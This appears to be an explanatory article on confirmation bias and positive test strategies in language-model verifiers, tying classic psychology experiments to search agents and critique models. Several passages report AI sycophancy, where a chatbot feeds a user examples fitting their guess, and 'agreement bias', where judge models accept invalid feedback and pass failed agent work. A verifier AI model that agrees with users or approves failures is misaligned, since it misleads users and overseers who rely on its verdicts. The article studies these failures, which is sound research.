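# Do language model verifiers test claims by looking for confirming cases?

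## What it means to test a claim with a confirming case

A verifier is a language model used to judge whether a claim, answer or hypothesis is correct. It can look for evidence it would expect to find if the claim were true, or for evidence that would show the claim is false. People face the same choice when they test a belief. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people make this choice, often under the name confirmation bias, and researchers have recently run versions of the same experiments on language models.

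Xiao and Yu, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), generated collections of short documents about invented people and events, so that a model could not answer from memory. In one collection, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The user guesses Maren Corvane, admits to being unsure, and asks the model, which has a keyword search tool, to check. If Corvane wrote the tables, a search for "Maren Corvane Tannerholt Meridian Tables" should return documents that say so, and a search for "Tannerholt Meridian Tables disputed authorship" should return no serious rival. The true author is Dagny Vantiel, and the collection holds a balanced set of documents for each candidate, so a model that searches only for Corvane can find considerable support for the wrong person.

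A model with a search tool of this kind is a search agent. It writes its own queries, chooses which documents to open and then answers. Other verifiers control less of the check, or a different part of it. An automated fact-checker labels a claim as supported or refuted. If it works from a fixed set of evidence, it chooses no tests and can go wrong only in how it interprets that evidence. A critique model examines an answer, either its own or another model's, and reports errors or gives a verdict. Often it is given only the answer and must devise its own tests.

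A verifier's check can become one-sided at four steps. The first is choosing the test, as with the two queries. The second is reading the result, where the verifier might take a document that calls Corvane the editor of the tables as evidence that Corvane wrote them. The third is changing the verdict by the right amount, since a model may register that a document names Vantiel and still answer Corvane. The fourth is deciding when to stop. A model that stops after two supporting documents, with most of its searches unused, has made a one-sided check even if it read both correctly.

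Xiao and Yu log whether evidence against the guess appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent finally answered. This log shows whether the agent failed to find the evidence or failed to open it. It is less useful when the agent opened the document but still answered wrongly, because the agent could have misread the document or read it correctly and given it too little weight.

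### The 2-4-6 experiment

Most of this research builds on an experiment reported in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down triples of their own, with a reason for choosing each, and after every triple he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule they announced was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found the right one, gave up or passed 45 minutes.

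The rule was only that the numbers increase, but the game used the triple 2-4-6 to suggest narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. Every triple that goes up by two also increases, so someone who tries only those triples will always hear "yes" and won't discover that their rule is too narrow.

One 19-year-old student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard "yes" each time, and announced that the rule was to keep adding two. That was wrong, so she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, which was also wrong. She announced two more versions of nearly the same idea before she tried 1-4-9 and found the rule, after 17 minutes.

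Six of the 29 students named the rule at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced anything. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study and reports that 21 eventually found the rule. Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, 10 got it right at the next announcement, after the experimenter told them what their own triples had not shown them, that their first rule was wrong. Wason remarks that real life has no such authority to say whether an inference is correct.

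To measure how each student tested, he also divided the number of triples that were incompatible with the student's written reasons by the number that were compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 among the 22 whose first answer was wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any incompatible triples before they announced their rule.

Those two averages support only limited conclusions. The students who were right at first also tried more triples, 8.0 on average against 3.68, so one-sided testing is confounded with early stopping. Wason also compared each written reason with all the triples that came after it, as well as the one beside it, so a student who dropped one guess for another could score incompatible triples without trying to refute anything. A 25-year-old woman who solved the game in nine minutes seems to have done roughly this.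 She guessed even numbers that rise by two, then even numbers that rise by four, then even numbers that fall by two, then any rising even numbers, and beside each triple she wrote a reason that it fitted. Her 1-17-23 didn't fit any of her earlier reasons, but the reason next to it was "ascending numbers". Her readiness to come up with new guesses may have helped her as much as any wish to prove the old ones wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues, who adapted the game for language models, compare each triple only with the guess that the model has just stated, so their ratios are not quite on the same scale as the figure of 1.79.

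A "no" in this game does not by itself refute a guess. The triple 6-4-2 breaks the true rule, but it also breaks the guess "goes up by two", so that guess could still be right. A triple that does not go up by two but still gets a "yes", such as 2-4-7, refutes the guess.

### Positive tests and confirmation bias

Wason concluded that very few of his students spontaneously tried to falsify their rules, that is, to obtain a result that cannot occur if the rule is right. The behaviour came to be known as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this the wrong name for it. What the record sheets show is which cases people chose, and the two psychologists wanted a term for that alone. A positive test, in their scheme, is a test of a case that should have the property in question if the hypothesis is true. A negative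 test is a test of a case that should lack it. For a student who believes in "goes up by two", 6-8-10 is a positive test and 2-4-7 a negative one. A general preference for positive tests is a positive test strategy. (They include under the same name the habit of picking cases already known to have the property and checking whether the hypothesis fits them, as when a doctor looks into the history of a patient with a diagnosis. The number game hardly leaves room for that.)

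The new name is more accurate because a positive test can come out against the hypothesis. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the triple 1-3-5 would have been a positive test of "goes up by two" and would have got a "no". Klayman and Ha argue that earlier writers did not distinguish two meanings of seeking disconfirmation: trying cases that the hypothesis says will fail, and trying cases that are likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. The two are the same in the 2-4-6 game only because the true rule is so broad.

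They found "confirmation bias" used for several other things. In research on correlation, it meant giving too much weight to the occasions when two events happen together. Elsewhere it meant discrediting or reinterpreting evidence against a belief one already holds, which concerns how people interpret a result, not how they choose a test. It also covered tests that carry little risk of an unwelcome answer. In one set of experiments, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert liked to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party. The answer reveals little, because introverts can answer the question too and their answers are similar to those of extroverts. Asking a supposed introvert "Are you shy?" is just as much a positive test, but the answer is informative.

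The term "confirmation bias" is best reserved for a tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes, and a run of positive tests does not prove that tendency. McKenzie's survey of the psychology, *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, defines the bias as testing or evaluating a hypothesis in a way that systematically leaves one too confident in it. By that definition, a student could test only triples like 8-10-12 and show no bias, provided the student remembered that such triples cannot reveal that a guessed rule is too narrow. One-sided testing causes overconfidence when it is combined with a second error. For example, people in social settings tend to answer "yes", so an interviewer who forgets this and asks questions to which "yes" is the confirming answer ends up overconfident. A verifier that asks yes-or-no questions of another model with a similar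 tendency would have the same problem.

The second fault can also lie in the size of the change of mind. McKenzie describes a planet with equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms and Fizos. One Glom in ten wears hula hoops, and so does every second Fizo. Someone who suspects that a creature is a Glom asks whether it wears them. A "no" should raise the probability of Glom from 0.50 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64,

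and by the same formula, Bayes' rule, a "yes" should lower it to 0.17. In an experiment with comparable percentages, people reported 0.62 and 0.27. They moved about the right distance on good news and not far enough on bad news. Since "no" comes up 70% of the time and "yes" 30%, their confidence after the answer averages about 0.515. A sound reasoner's has to average exactly 0.50, because nobody can expect in advance that a fair question will leave them more convinced. The drift is small for one question, but it always favours the starting guess.

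Work on language models does not use the term "confirmation bias" consistently. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of rule-discovery games for models, uses it for the proportion of positive tests in a game. Jhaveri and colleagues use it for a low incompatible-to-compatible ratio. They acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection and answer that their hidden rules are generally broad, as in the original game.

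In search, a positive test is a query for documents that should exist if the claim is true, and a negative test is a query for documents that should not. Many queries are neither, such as "Tannerholt Meridian Tables author", which favours no candidate. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research in which people looked up "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" when they could have looked up "caffeine health effects". The wording of a query also doesn't determine what it returns. A search for Corvane might turn up a biography with a birth date fifty years after the tables appeared. Xiao and Yu therefore classify a query by whether the page of results holds more documents for the guess or against it. They point out that this method has a weakness, because a keyword tool favours documents that contain the words of the query.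 A model that merely repeats the name in the question will therefore get a slanted page even if it was not looking for confirmation.

When the claim is an answer, the property to test is usually whether something solves the problem. Suppose a critique model has to check the answer "x = 3" to the equation x² = 9. Substituting 3 is a positive test, and 3 satisfies the equation. Substituting −3 is a negative test, because −3 should fail if 3 is the only solution. But −3 also satisfies the equation, so the answer is incomplete. If the answer had been "x = 4", the positive test would have been enough to refute it.

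### Sycophancy and the habit of accepting

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe, can lead to the same query as a positive test strategy. A model may search only for Corvane because Corvane is the hypothesis under test, or because the user seems to hope that Corvane is right.

Batista and Griffiths separated the two in people by not letting them choose the tests. Their 557 participants played a version of the 2-4-6 game in which the hidden rule was "all even numbers". Participants stated a guess in each of three rounds, and between rounds a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat, supplied the next triple. When the triples came from a random list unrelated to the guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot was instructed to supply triples that fitted the guess, 8.4% did, and when it had no special instructions, 5.9% did. The gap seems to arise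 because the chatbot's examples depended on the guess. Participants chose no triples, so their own test strategy cannot explain it. Warmth of tone does not look like the main cause either, since 11.8% succeeded with a chatbot instructed to flatter them. Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that a perfectly rational user who treats examples that depend on the guess as independent evidence will grow surer of the guess without getting closer to the truth.

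Confirmation bias is harder to separate from sycophancy when a model does its own searching. Xiao and Yu asked their question with no guess, with a wrong guess from the user, with a correct one, and with an instruction that the model state its own hypothesis before searching. The last version leaves no user opinion to please, but the model's own guess also differs in content from the user's and may well be right, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of whose guess it was. They conclude that the effects of a user's guess are compatible with confirmation bias, sycophancy, or plain trust in the user. Such trust is not necessarily a fault, since a user's guess is often some evidence.

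Some verifiers also accept too much regardless of who is asking. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by students. Most of the models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which the paper calls "agreeableness bias". Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge that accepted everything would have had an overall accuracy above 90%, which would have hidden the problem. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports "agreement bias" in models that watch an agent use websites, computers or a robot arm and then judge whether it did the task. Some of these verifiers caught only half of the failures, even though no user had offered an opinion for them to agree with.

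Both results come from counting verdicts, which cannot show which tests a model chose, or whether it ran any. Changing the wording of the prompt might distinguish the explanations. If a user remarks that a wrong answer looks wrong, a sycophantic verifier should reject it, while one that simply accepts answers should still pass it. If the prompt instead leaves out the user and asks the verifier to test the hypothesis that the answer contains an error, a verifier with a positive test strategy should look for errors, because the hypothesis predicts them.

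## When a confirming case is the better test

Whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. Klayman and Ha compare H, the set of cases that fit the hypothesis, with T, the set that fit the target rule (the true rule the tester is trying to discover). A positive test picks a case inside H, and a negative test picks one outside it. The hypothesis is right only if H and T are identical, so any case in one set but not the other refutes it.

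### Five ways a guess can relate to the true rule

The table again takes "goes up by two" as the guess, H, and gives an example of a true rule, T, for each way the two can be related.

| The guess is | True rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | increasing numbers | cannot refute it, as in Wason's game | can refute it: 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
| too broad | consecutive even numbers | can refute it: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | cannot refute it, since every triple of consecutive even numbers goes up by two |
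| overlapping | three even numbers | can refute it: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | can refute it: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| disjoint | decreasing numbers | always refutes it: 6-8-10 gets a "no" | can refute it: 9-5-1 gets a "yes" |
| identical | goes up by two | cannot refute it | cannot refute it |

In Wason's game, the guess and the true rule cannot be disjoint, because the starting triple 2-4-6 fits the true rule and any sensible guess. If the two are identical, the tester can prove the guess right only by trying every possible case, which requires the number of cases to be finite.

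Suppose Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers" and a student had guessed "goes up by two". If the student had tried only triples that broke the guess, the answer would have been "no" every time. The student would have ended up as confident in a wrong guess as the students who tried only triples that fitted. A tester usually can't tell which of these situations they are in.

The two tests also find different mistakes. Suppose a model lists the products that a company has recalled. Checking whether each listed product was recalled is a positive test, which finds products that should not be on the list. Checking products that are not on the list is a negative test, which finds omissions. Klayman and Ha point out that one kind of mistake often matters more than the other. A personnel director who worries far more about hiring an incompetent person than about passing over a good one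 should follow up on the people judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary treatment, so it makes sense to re-examine people who tested negative.

### How likely each test is to refute the guess

A tester who cares equally about both mistakes, and only wants to know whether the hypothesis is right, would do well to pick the test that is more likely to refute it if it is wrong. Klayman and Ha write z+ for the probability that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and z− for the probability that a negative test does:

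z+ = P(not T | H)

z− = P(T | not H)

So z+ is the share of cases inside H that lack the property, and z− is the share of cases outside H that have it. The tester does not know either number, but the relation between them depends on two quantities that are easier to estimate. Let h be the share of all cases that fit the hypothesis and t the share that fit the true rule. The members of T are of two kinds, those that the hypothesis covers and those that it misses:

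t = h(1 − z+) + (1 − h)z−

If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the true rule does, then t = h. Subtracting h from both sides leaves 0 = −h·z+ + (1 − h)z−, and so

z− = z+ · h/(1 − h)

When h is below one half, h/(1 − h) is below 1, so the positive test is more likely than the negative test to refute the hypothesis.

For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases fit the hypothesis, so that h = 0.1, and 100 fit the true rule. If 30 of the 100 cases inside H lack the property, then z+ = 0.3. The hypothesis then covers 70 members of T, and the other 30 are among the 900 cases outside H, so z− = 30/900, or about 0.033. Both groups contain 30 mistakes, but the group outside H is nine times as large, so someone who draws cases at random will need about three positive tests to find a mistake, or about 30 negative ones.

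Klayman and Ha think most everyday hypotheses concern minorities of this sort. One of their examples is schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people. They add that if 80% of a population had some disease, people would probably start asking what made the other 20% immune, and the property of interest would be rare again.

The 2-4-6 game fails the other condition, that the hypothesis is about the same size as the true rule. With whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are a million possible triples. Of these, 161,700 fit the true rule, "increasing", and only 96 fit the guess, "goes up by two". The true rule covers a minority of triples, about one in six, but that is still more than a thousand times as many as the guess covers. Here z+ is 0 and z− is about 0.16, so a student who wrote down triples at random would have refuted the guess after about six attempts. If a guess instead covers more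 cases than the true rule, but still less than half of all cases, positive tests look even better than they do under the formula for equal sizes.

Both z+ and z− are averages over cases drawn at random, but a good tester chooses cases deliberately. Someone who suspects that the guess "goes up by two" is too narrow would try 2-4-7, which breaks it by a single unit, long before 83-12-40. Well-chosen negative tests can therefore do much better than 0.033. Choosing well also improves positive tests. The odd triple 1-3-5 is a better test of the guess than another row of even numbers.

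Testers may also find omissions more easily by checking whether cases already known to have the property fit the hypothesis, if they can get such cases. In the example with 1,000 cases, 30 of the 100 members of T lie outside H, so 30% of these checks would refute the hypothesis, compared with 3.3% of negative tests. Both methods find the same mistakes. Klayman and Ha give the example of meteorologists who want to know which weather conditions produce tornadoes. They can go where they expect tornadoes and study places where people have seen one. Searching for tornadoes in weather that should not produce any would take far longer.

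All of this assumes that the feedback is always right. With feedback that is sometimes wrong, even the best available hypothesis will fail some of its tests, and a failure is only evidence against it. Klayman and Ha write ε+ for the rate at which the best hypothesis would fail positive tests. If p is the tester's present confidence that their own hypothesis is the best one, they show that a positive test will change that confidence by

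2p(z+ − ε+)

on average, counting changes in both directions, where z+ is now the tester's own estimate of how often the hypothesis will fail. The formula for negative tests has the same form. The better test is then the one whose failure rate most exceeds the rate that errors alone would produce. With z+ = 0.3 and z− = 0.033, positive tests keep their advantage if errors are rare. They lose it if positive tests of a perfectly good hypothesis would fail 28% of the time anyway and negative tests would never fail, because 0.02 is less than 0.033. A verifier whose search tool often misses documents that exist is in something like this position when it looks for support and finds none.

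The formula also weakens the idea that testers learn only from refutations. If the tester thinks a hypothesis will probably fail (z+ is above one half), a success will change their confidence more than a failure would.

### When the tester has thought of only a few of the rival rules

Klayman and Ha ask how to test one hypothesis, but often the aim is to find the right one among many. Perfors and Navarro (2009), in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, treat this search as a game of twenty questions. As in Wason's game, the learner proposes cases, and each "yes" or "no" eliminates the rules that predicted the opposite answer.

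If the learner has a complete list of equally likely rules, the best case to propose is one that fits half of the remaining rules, because either answer then removes half of the list. Each such answer gives one bit of information, so a learner who starts with 128 rules and can always halve the list needs seven questions. This learner has no reason to prefer positive tests.

But people who play the number game don't have a complete list. Suppose the learner has thought of only seven of the 128 rules, and that each rule accepts about 20% of cases. Whatever case the learner proposes, about 24 of the other 121 rules will accept it. The most informative case would be one that 64 rules accept. A case that all seven known rules accept brings the total up to about 31, while one that all seven reject leaves it at 24. The positive test therefore yields about 0.80 bits and the negative test about 0.70.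 The learner cannot control which unknown rules accept a case, but most of them will reject it, and choosing a case that the known rules accept partly makes up for that.

Perfors and Navarro simulated this situation with 128 random rules and 50 possible questions. Positive tests eliminated rules faster than negative tests, at a rate indistinguishable on their graph from that of the best possible strategy. A learner who tried to split the seven known rules evenly was slightly more likely to have identified the rule after a given number of questions than one who used positive tests, and both did far better than one who used negative tests. Splitting the known rules evenly becomes the best strategy as the learner comes to know a larger share of the surviving rules.

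The argument depends on most rules being sparse, meaning that they accept only a small share of cases. This doesn't hold across all possible rules, as Perfors and Navarro acknowledge, because every sparse rule such as "divisible by 12" has an opposite, "not divisible by 12", that accepts nearly everything. Their claim is about the rules that people find plausible. To check it, they asked 16 people to list every rule they could think of that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The answers contained 70 different rules. Of the rules that at least two people listed, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer, and the average coverage was 21%. The average fell to 10% when they weighted each rule inversely to the number of people who had listed it, but that seems the wrong way to weight them. Even numbers and odd numbers were among the most popular answers, and each covers half of the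 range, so giving more weight to popular rules would raise the average. A study of 16 people listing rules about numbers also can't show whether hypotheses in medicine or fact-checking are sparse, which Perfors and Navarro leave open.

They also assume that the rules are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about the rest. The possible answers in twenty questions are not independent. A player who asks whether the thing is an animal can nearly halve the possibilities without being able to list them, because so many of them are animals. A search agent trying to find out who wrote a set of astronomical tables could likewise start with the century or the language, which would rule out many authors whose names it has never encountered. A verifier choosing among four given answers has a complete list, so it should look for evidence that distinguishes them.

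In *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, Austerweil and Griffiths (2011) prove a stronger result under a stricter assumption, that every hypothesis about a sequence makes a single prediction about the next event. Testing the current hypothesis's prediction then maximizes both the expected information and the probability of refuting that hypothesis. They assume that people make predictions by Bayesian inference and test the hypothesis they consider most probable.

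Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2 and 4 and considers three rules for the next number: add two (6), double it (8) and square it (16). The learner gives these rules probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The answer to "Is it 6?" refutes the favourite 50% of the time, compared with 30% for "Is it 8?" and 20% for "Is it 16?". The expected information is 1.00, 0.88 and 0.72 bits, so the positive test, "Is it 6?", is best on both counts. It is still the best if the favourite has a probability of 0.8, because the two rivals then share only 0.2.

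Austerweil and Griffiths support their two assumptions with four experiments. In two of them, a simple Bayesian model accounted for people's predictions about number sequences. In the other two, changing the prior probability of hypotheses changed which ones people tested. The proof does not cover Wason's game, because a rule such as "increasing numbers" allows any number of continuations.

If positive testing is good only when the property is rare, it matters whether people notice when it is common. *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search* (Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors, 2016) found that people asked for less positive evidence as hypotheses covered more cases, and were more likely to ask for negative evidence when hypotheses were large. In *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination* (Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2014), participants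 sorted 64 drawings of plankton as rich or poor in an invented substance. They were first told that 25%, 50% or 75% of the plankton were rich, and they could ask to see a labelled example of either kind. Examples from the smaller group give more information about where the boundary lies, and participants who had a preference tended to ask for those, whether the smaller group was rich or poor.

Many participants did not make this adjustment. Asking for equal numbers of both kinds was the most popular strategy in every condition, and the shift towards the smaller group was statistically significant only in trials with nearly perfect scores. Langsford and colleagues also excluded 121 of the 301 people who finished the task, most of them because they had never asked for a label. Participants still slightly preferred the group named as the target, which made up 52% of all requests. These requests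 are also not quite positive tests, because participants asked for a known member of a group and so could not get "no" as an answer.

### A test's power and its direction

Skov and Sherman, in an experiment from 1986, separated the direction of a test from its power to discriminate, meaning how differently it tends to come out when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This is the experiment with the two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos. Participants saw a list of features with the percentage of each kind that had them, and chose two features to ask an invisible creature about. Four of the features, as McKenzie gives them, show the design:

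| Feature | Gloms | Fizos | Direction, if the guess is Glom | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gurgles a lot | 90% | 50% | positive | 0.15 bits |
| wears hula hoops | 10% | 50% | negative | 0.15 bits |
| plays the harmonica | 72% | 68% | positive | 0.001 bits |
| eats iron ore | 28% | 32% | negative | 0.001 bits |

The questions about gurgling and the harmonica are both positive tests of "this is a Glom", since a Glom is more likely than a Fizo to answer "yes" to either. But the gurgling question is about a hundred times as informative. The question about hula hoops is a negative test, and it is exactly as informative as the gurgling question. Whether a test is positive or negative depends on which creature is more likely to have the feature, and how informative it is depends on the gap between the percentages of Gloms and Fizos that have it.

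The participants mostly chose questions for their power to discriminate, which psychologists call diagnosticity. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, quote the conclusion that "diagnosticity was the main determinant of question selection". When people could ask either a powerful question whose "yes" would count against their guess or a weak one whose "yes" would support it, they almost always chose the powerful one. When the questions were equally powerful, they tended to choose the one whose "yes" would support the guess. For example, people testing for a Glom tended to ask about gurgling rather than hula hoops. This preference does no harm as long as they interpret the answer correctly.

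### A fact-check worked through

The same calculation applies to a search. Suppose a post says that a town council has banned bicycles from the main street, and that a verifier thinks the claim as likely to be true as false. It can search for a record that supports the claim, such as the minutes of the meeting, or for a refutation, such as a denial by the council. The figures here are invented:

| Query | Finds something if the claim is true | Finds something if it is false | Expected information |
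|---|---|---|---|
| supporting record | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 bits |
| refutation | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |
| supporting record, after many sites have copied a hoax | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.02 bits |

Expected information gain is the average amount by which a test will reduce the tester's uncertainty. For a claim with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The search for a supporting record succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. By Bayes' rule a success raises the probability of the claim to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, and a failure lowers it to 0.05/0.45 = 0.11. The uncertainty that remains is 0.68 bits after a success and 0.50 after a failure, so the expected gain is

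1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50) = 0.40 bits

A search for a refutation finds one 27.5% of the time, which lowers the probability that the claim is true to 0.09. Otherwise the probability rises to only 0.66, because half of all false claims of this kind have no refutation to find. The expected information gain is 0.21 bits. If a verifier had to decide after one search, it would be right 85% of the time by looking for support and 72.5% of the time by looking for a refutation.

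The search for support is also the more likely of the two to produce evidence against the claim. It finds nothing 45% of the time, which is strong evidence against a claim that should have left a record if it were true. A verifier that looks for confirmation in this case is still testing the claim, provided that it treats the missing record as evidence.

Now suppose the claim is the kind of hoax that many websites copy from one another. Supporting pages turn up with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. Finding one raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to only 0.53, the expected gain drops to 0.02 bits, and a verdict based on this search alone would be right 55% of the time. If the chances of finding a refutation have stayed the same, searching for one now has about ten times the expected gain of searching for support. The first query is still a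 positive test with the same wording, but it is much less informative because a false claim now produces supporting pages almost as often as a true one.

Copying also reduces the value of a second search for support. Suppose that, in the original case without a hoax, the verifier has found its supporting record and reached 0.82. If a second search for support would draw on a separate source with the same reliability, it is worth 0.26 bits, while a search for a refutation is worth 0.15, so looking for more support is still the better choice. But if it would only return copies of the first record, it is worth nothing, and the verifier should look for a refutation.

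### What a verifier has to know

The easiest probability to overlook is the chance of getting the same result if the claim is false. Doherty and colleagues describe an experiment by Kern and Doherty (1982) in which 65 advanced medical students had to decide which of two invented diseases a patient had. The patient had a fever and a rash, and the students learned that 84% of people with disease A get the rash. They could then uncover one of three other numbers, and the only useful one was the percentage of people with disease B who get the rash. Eleven of the 65 chose the useful number on both of their problems. The students were no less capable than Skov and Sherman's participants, but they had not been shown the two percentages side by side.

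Naming the alternative seems to help. In an experiment by Trope and Mackie (1987), which Doherty and colleagues also describe, people wrote questions that distinguished well between hypotheses when they had a specific rival hypothesis to consider, but not when the rival was left open. For a verifier, "Did Corvane write the tables?" leaves the rival open, while "Was it Corvane or Vantiel?" prompts it to consider what evidence each candidate would have left. Practice also helped in a 1981 study by Doherty and others, but people learned to choose the useful number only if they found out that their conclusion was wrong and then saw the two numbers that belonged together.

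A verifier that is looking for a rule, rather than checking a single fact, also needs a rough idea of how common the property is and whether its guess covers about the right number of cases. The second is harder to judge. A student who has just thought of "goes up by two" has no particular reason to suspect that the true rule covers a thousand times as many triples. One precaution is to run a few tests well outside the guess before relying on positive tests, since a "yes" there suggests that the guess is too narrow.

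In search, the verifier needs information about how often its tool misses documents that exist and whether two pages that agree have a common source. It could estimate some of this directly. Before treating ten supporting pages as evidence for a claim, it could run the same kind of query on similar claims known to be false and count how many also turn up ten supporting pages.

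## Choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule

Unlike a player of the 2-4-6 game, who has to think of a rule before testing it, a fact-checker is given the claim and only has to decide which evidence to look at. In 1966 Wason devised a task that works the same way, known as the selection task or four-card task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, B, 3 and 4, and the rule is that if a card has an A, it also has a 3. Participants must pick the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

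Only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. The A card might have such a number on its back, and the 4 might have an A on its back. The B can't break the rule, whatever number is on its back. The 3 can't either, because the rule allows a 3 to go with any letter. The logically correct choice is therefore to turn over the A and the 4. Psychologists write the rule as "if p, then q" and call the cards p (A), not-p (B), q (3) and not-q (4), so the correct choice is p and not-q.

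Most people don't choose the correct cards, p and not-q. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, cite early results in which 46% of participants chose p and q, 33% chose p alone, and 4% chose p and not-q. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 104 experiments with abstract rules of this sort and found that 39% chose p and q and 19% chose correctly. The pooled percentages count only people who made one of the four standard choices, so they overstate how common the correct choice was.

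In Klayman and Ha's terms, turning over the A is a positive test. Turning over the 3 is the related habit of checking whether a case known to have the property fits the hypothesis. In the number game, that check can show that a guess is too narrow, but in the card task it can't refute the rule.

### Confirmation bias or matching bias

Wason thought that people chose A and 3 because they were looking for a card that confirmed the rule. The psychologist Jonathan Evans proposed in the 1970s that they were picking the cards that the rule names, a tendency called matching bias. The two explanations predict the same choice for the rule above, but they come apart if the rule contains a "not":

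| | "If A, then 3" | "If A, then not 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Logically correct | A and 4 | A and 3 |
| Confirmation bias predicts | A and 3 | A and 4 |
| Matching bias predicts | A and 3 | A and 3 |

Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, ran this comparison online with a large sample, giving each person a single rule. With the plain rule, 50% of 336 people picked the number that the rule named and 19% picked the other number. With "not" before the number, 56% of 300 people picked the named number and 18% the other. Adding "not" reversed which of the two cards could break the rule, but people's choices hardly changed. Because the named number could break the negated rule, someone who saw only the results for that rule might have concluded that people are rather good at falsification.

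Matching was weaker for the letters. When the rule was "If not A, then 3", 63% of people correctly picked the B card and 33% picked the A card.

Psychologists disagree about why people match. One explanation is that the words on the cards catch their attention. If so, a card that reads "a number which is not 3" should be as attractive as one that reads "3", and matching should disappear. It did in an earlier experiment with 32 people, but in a much larger sample, Stahl and colleagues found that matching fell only to about two thirds of its usual level. Their analysis favours another explanation, that a "not" in the rule leads some people to test the opposite rule. Given "If A, then not 3", they test "If A, then 3" in the usual way, by turning over the A and the 3.

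### Why p and q can be the informative cards

Oaksford and Chater questioned whether the logically correct answer is the right standard. Suppose you want to know whether eating tripe makes people ill, and you can question four people: one who has eaten tripe, one who hasn't, one who feels ill and one who feels well. If the person who feels well has eaten tripe, the hypothesis is refuted. But few people eat tripe and most people feel well, so you will probably learn nothing by asking. Asking the ill person is more promising, because it would be a striking coincidence for that person to have just eaten tripe if the hypothesis were false.

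To make this precise, they treat the task as a choice between two hypotheses, that q always follows p and that p and q are independent, and they rank the cards by expected information gain. The example here uses a later version of the model, which Oaksford and Chater, in *Optimal data selection*, set up so that p and q are equally common under both hypotheses. Let P(p) = 0.1 and P(q) = 0.2. Out of 100 cards, the two hypotheses then predict:

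| | p and q | p and not-q | not-p and q | not-p and not-q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q always follows p | 10 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| p and q are independent | 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 |

Of the 20 cards with q, 10 have p on the back if the rule is true, and 2 do if p and q are independent. If the tester starts with even odds, turning over a q card will reveal a p with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. A p raises the probability of the rule to 0.83, leaving 0.65 bits of uncertainty, and a not-p lowers it to 0.36, leaving 0.94 bits. The expected gain is

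1 − (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.94) = 0.15 bits

The same calculation for all four cards gives:

| Card turned over | Possible finding | Its probability if the rule is true | Its probability if independent | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.61 bits |
| q | p | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 bits |
| not-q | p | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 bits |
| not-p | q | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 bits |

The not-q card is the one that could refute the rule, but it has only a 5% chance of doing so. The other 95% of the time, the probability of the rule rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. How often people pick each card follows the same order as the gains. In the 34 experiments that Oaksford and Chater pooled, 89% of participants picked p, 62% picked q, 25% picked not-q and 16% picked not-p.

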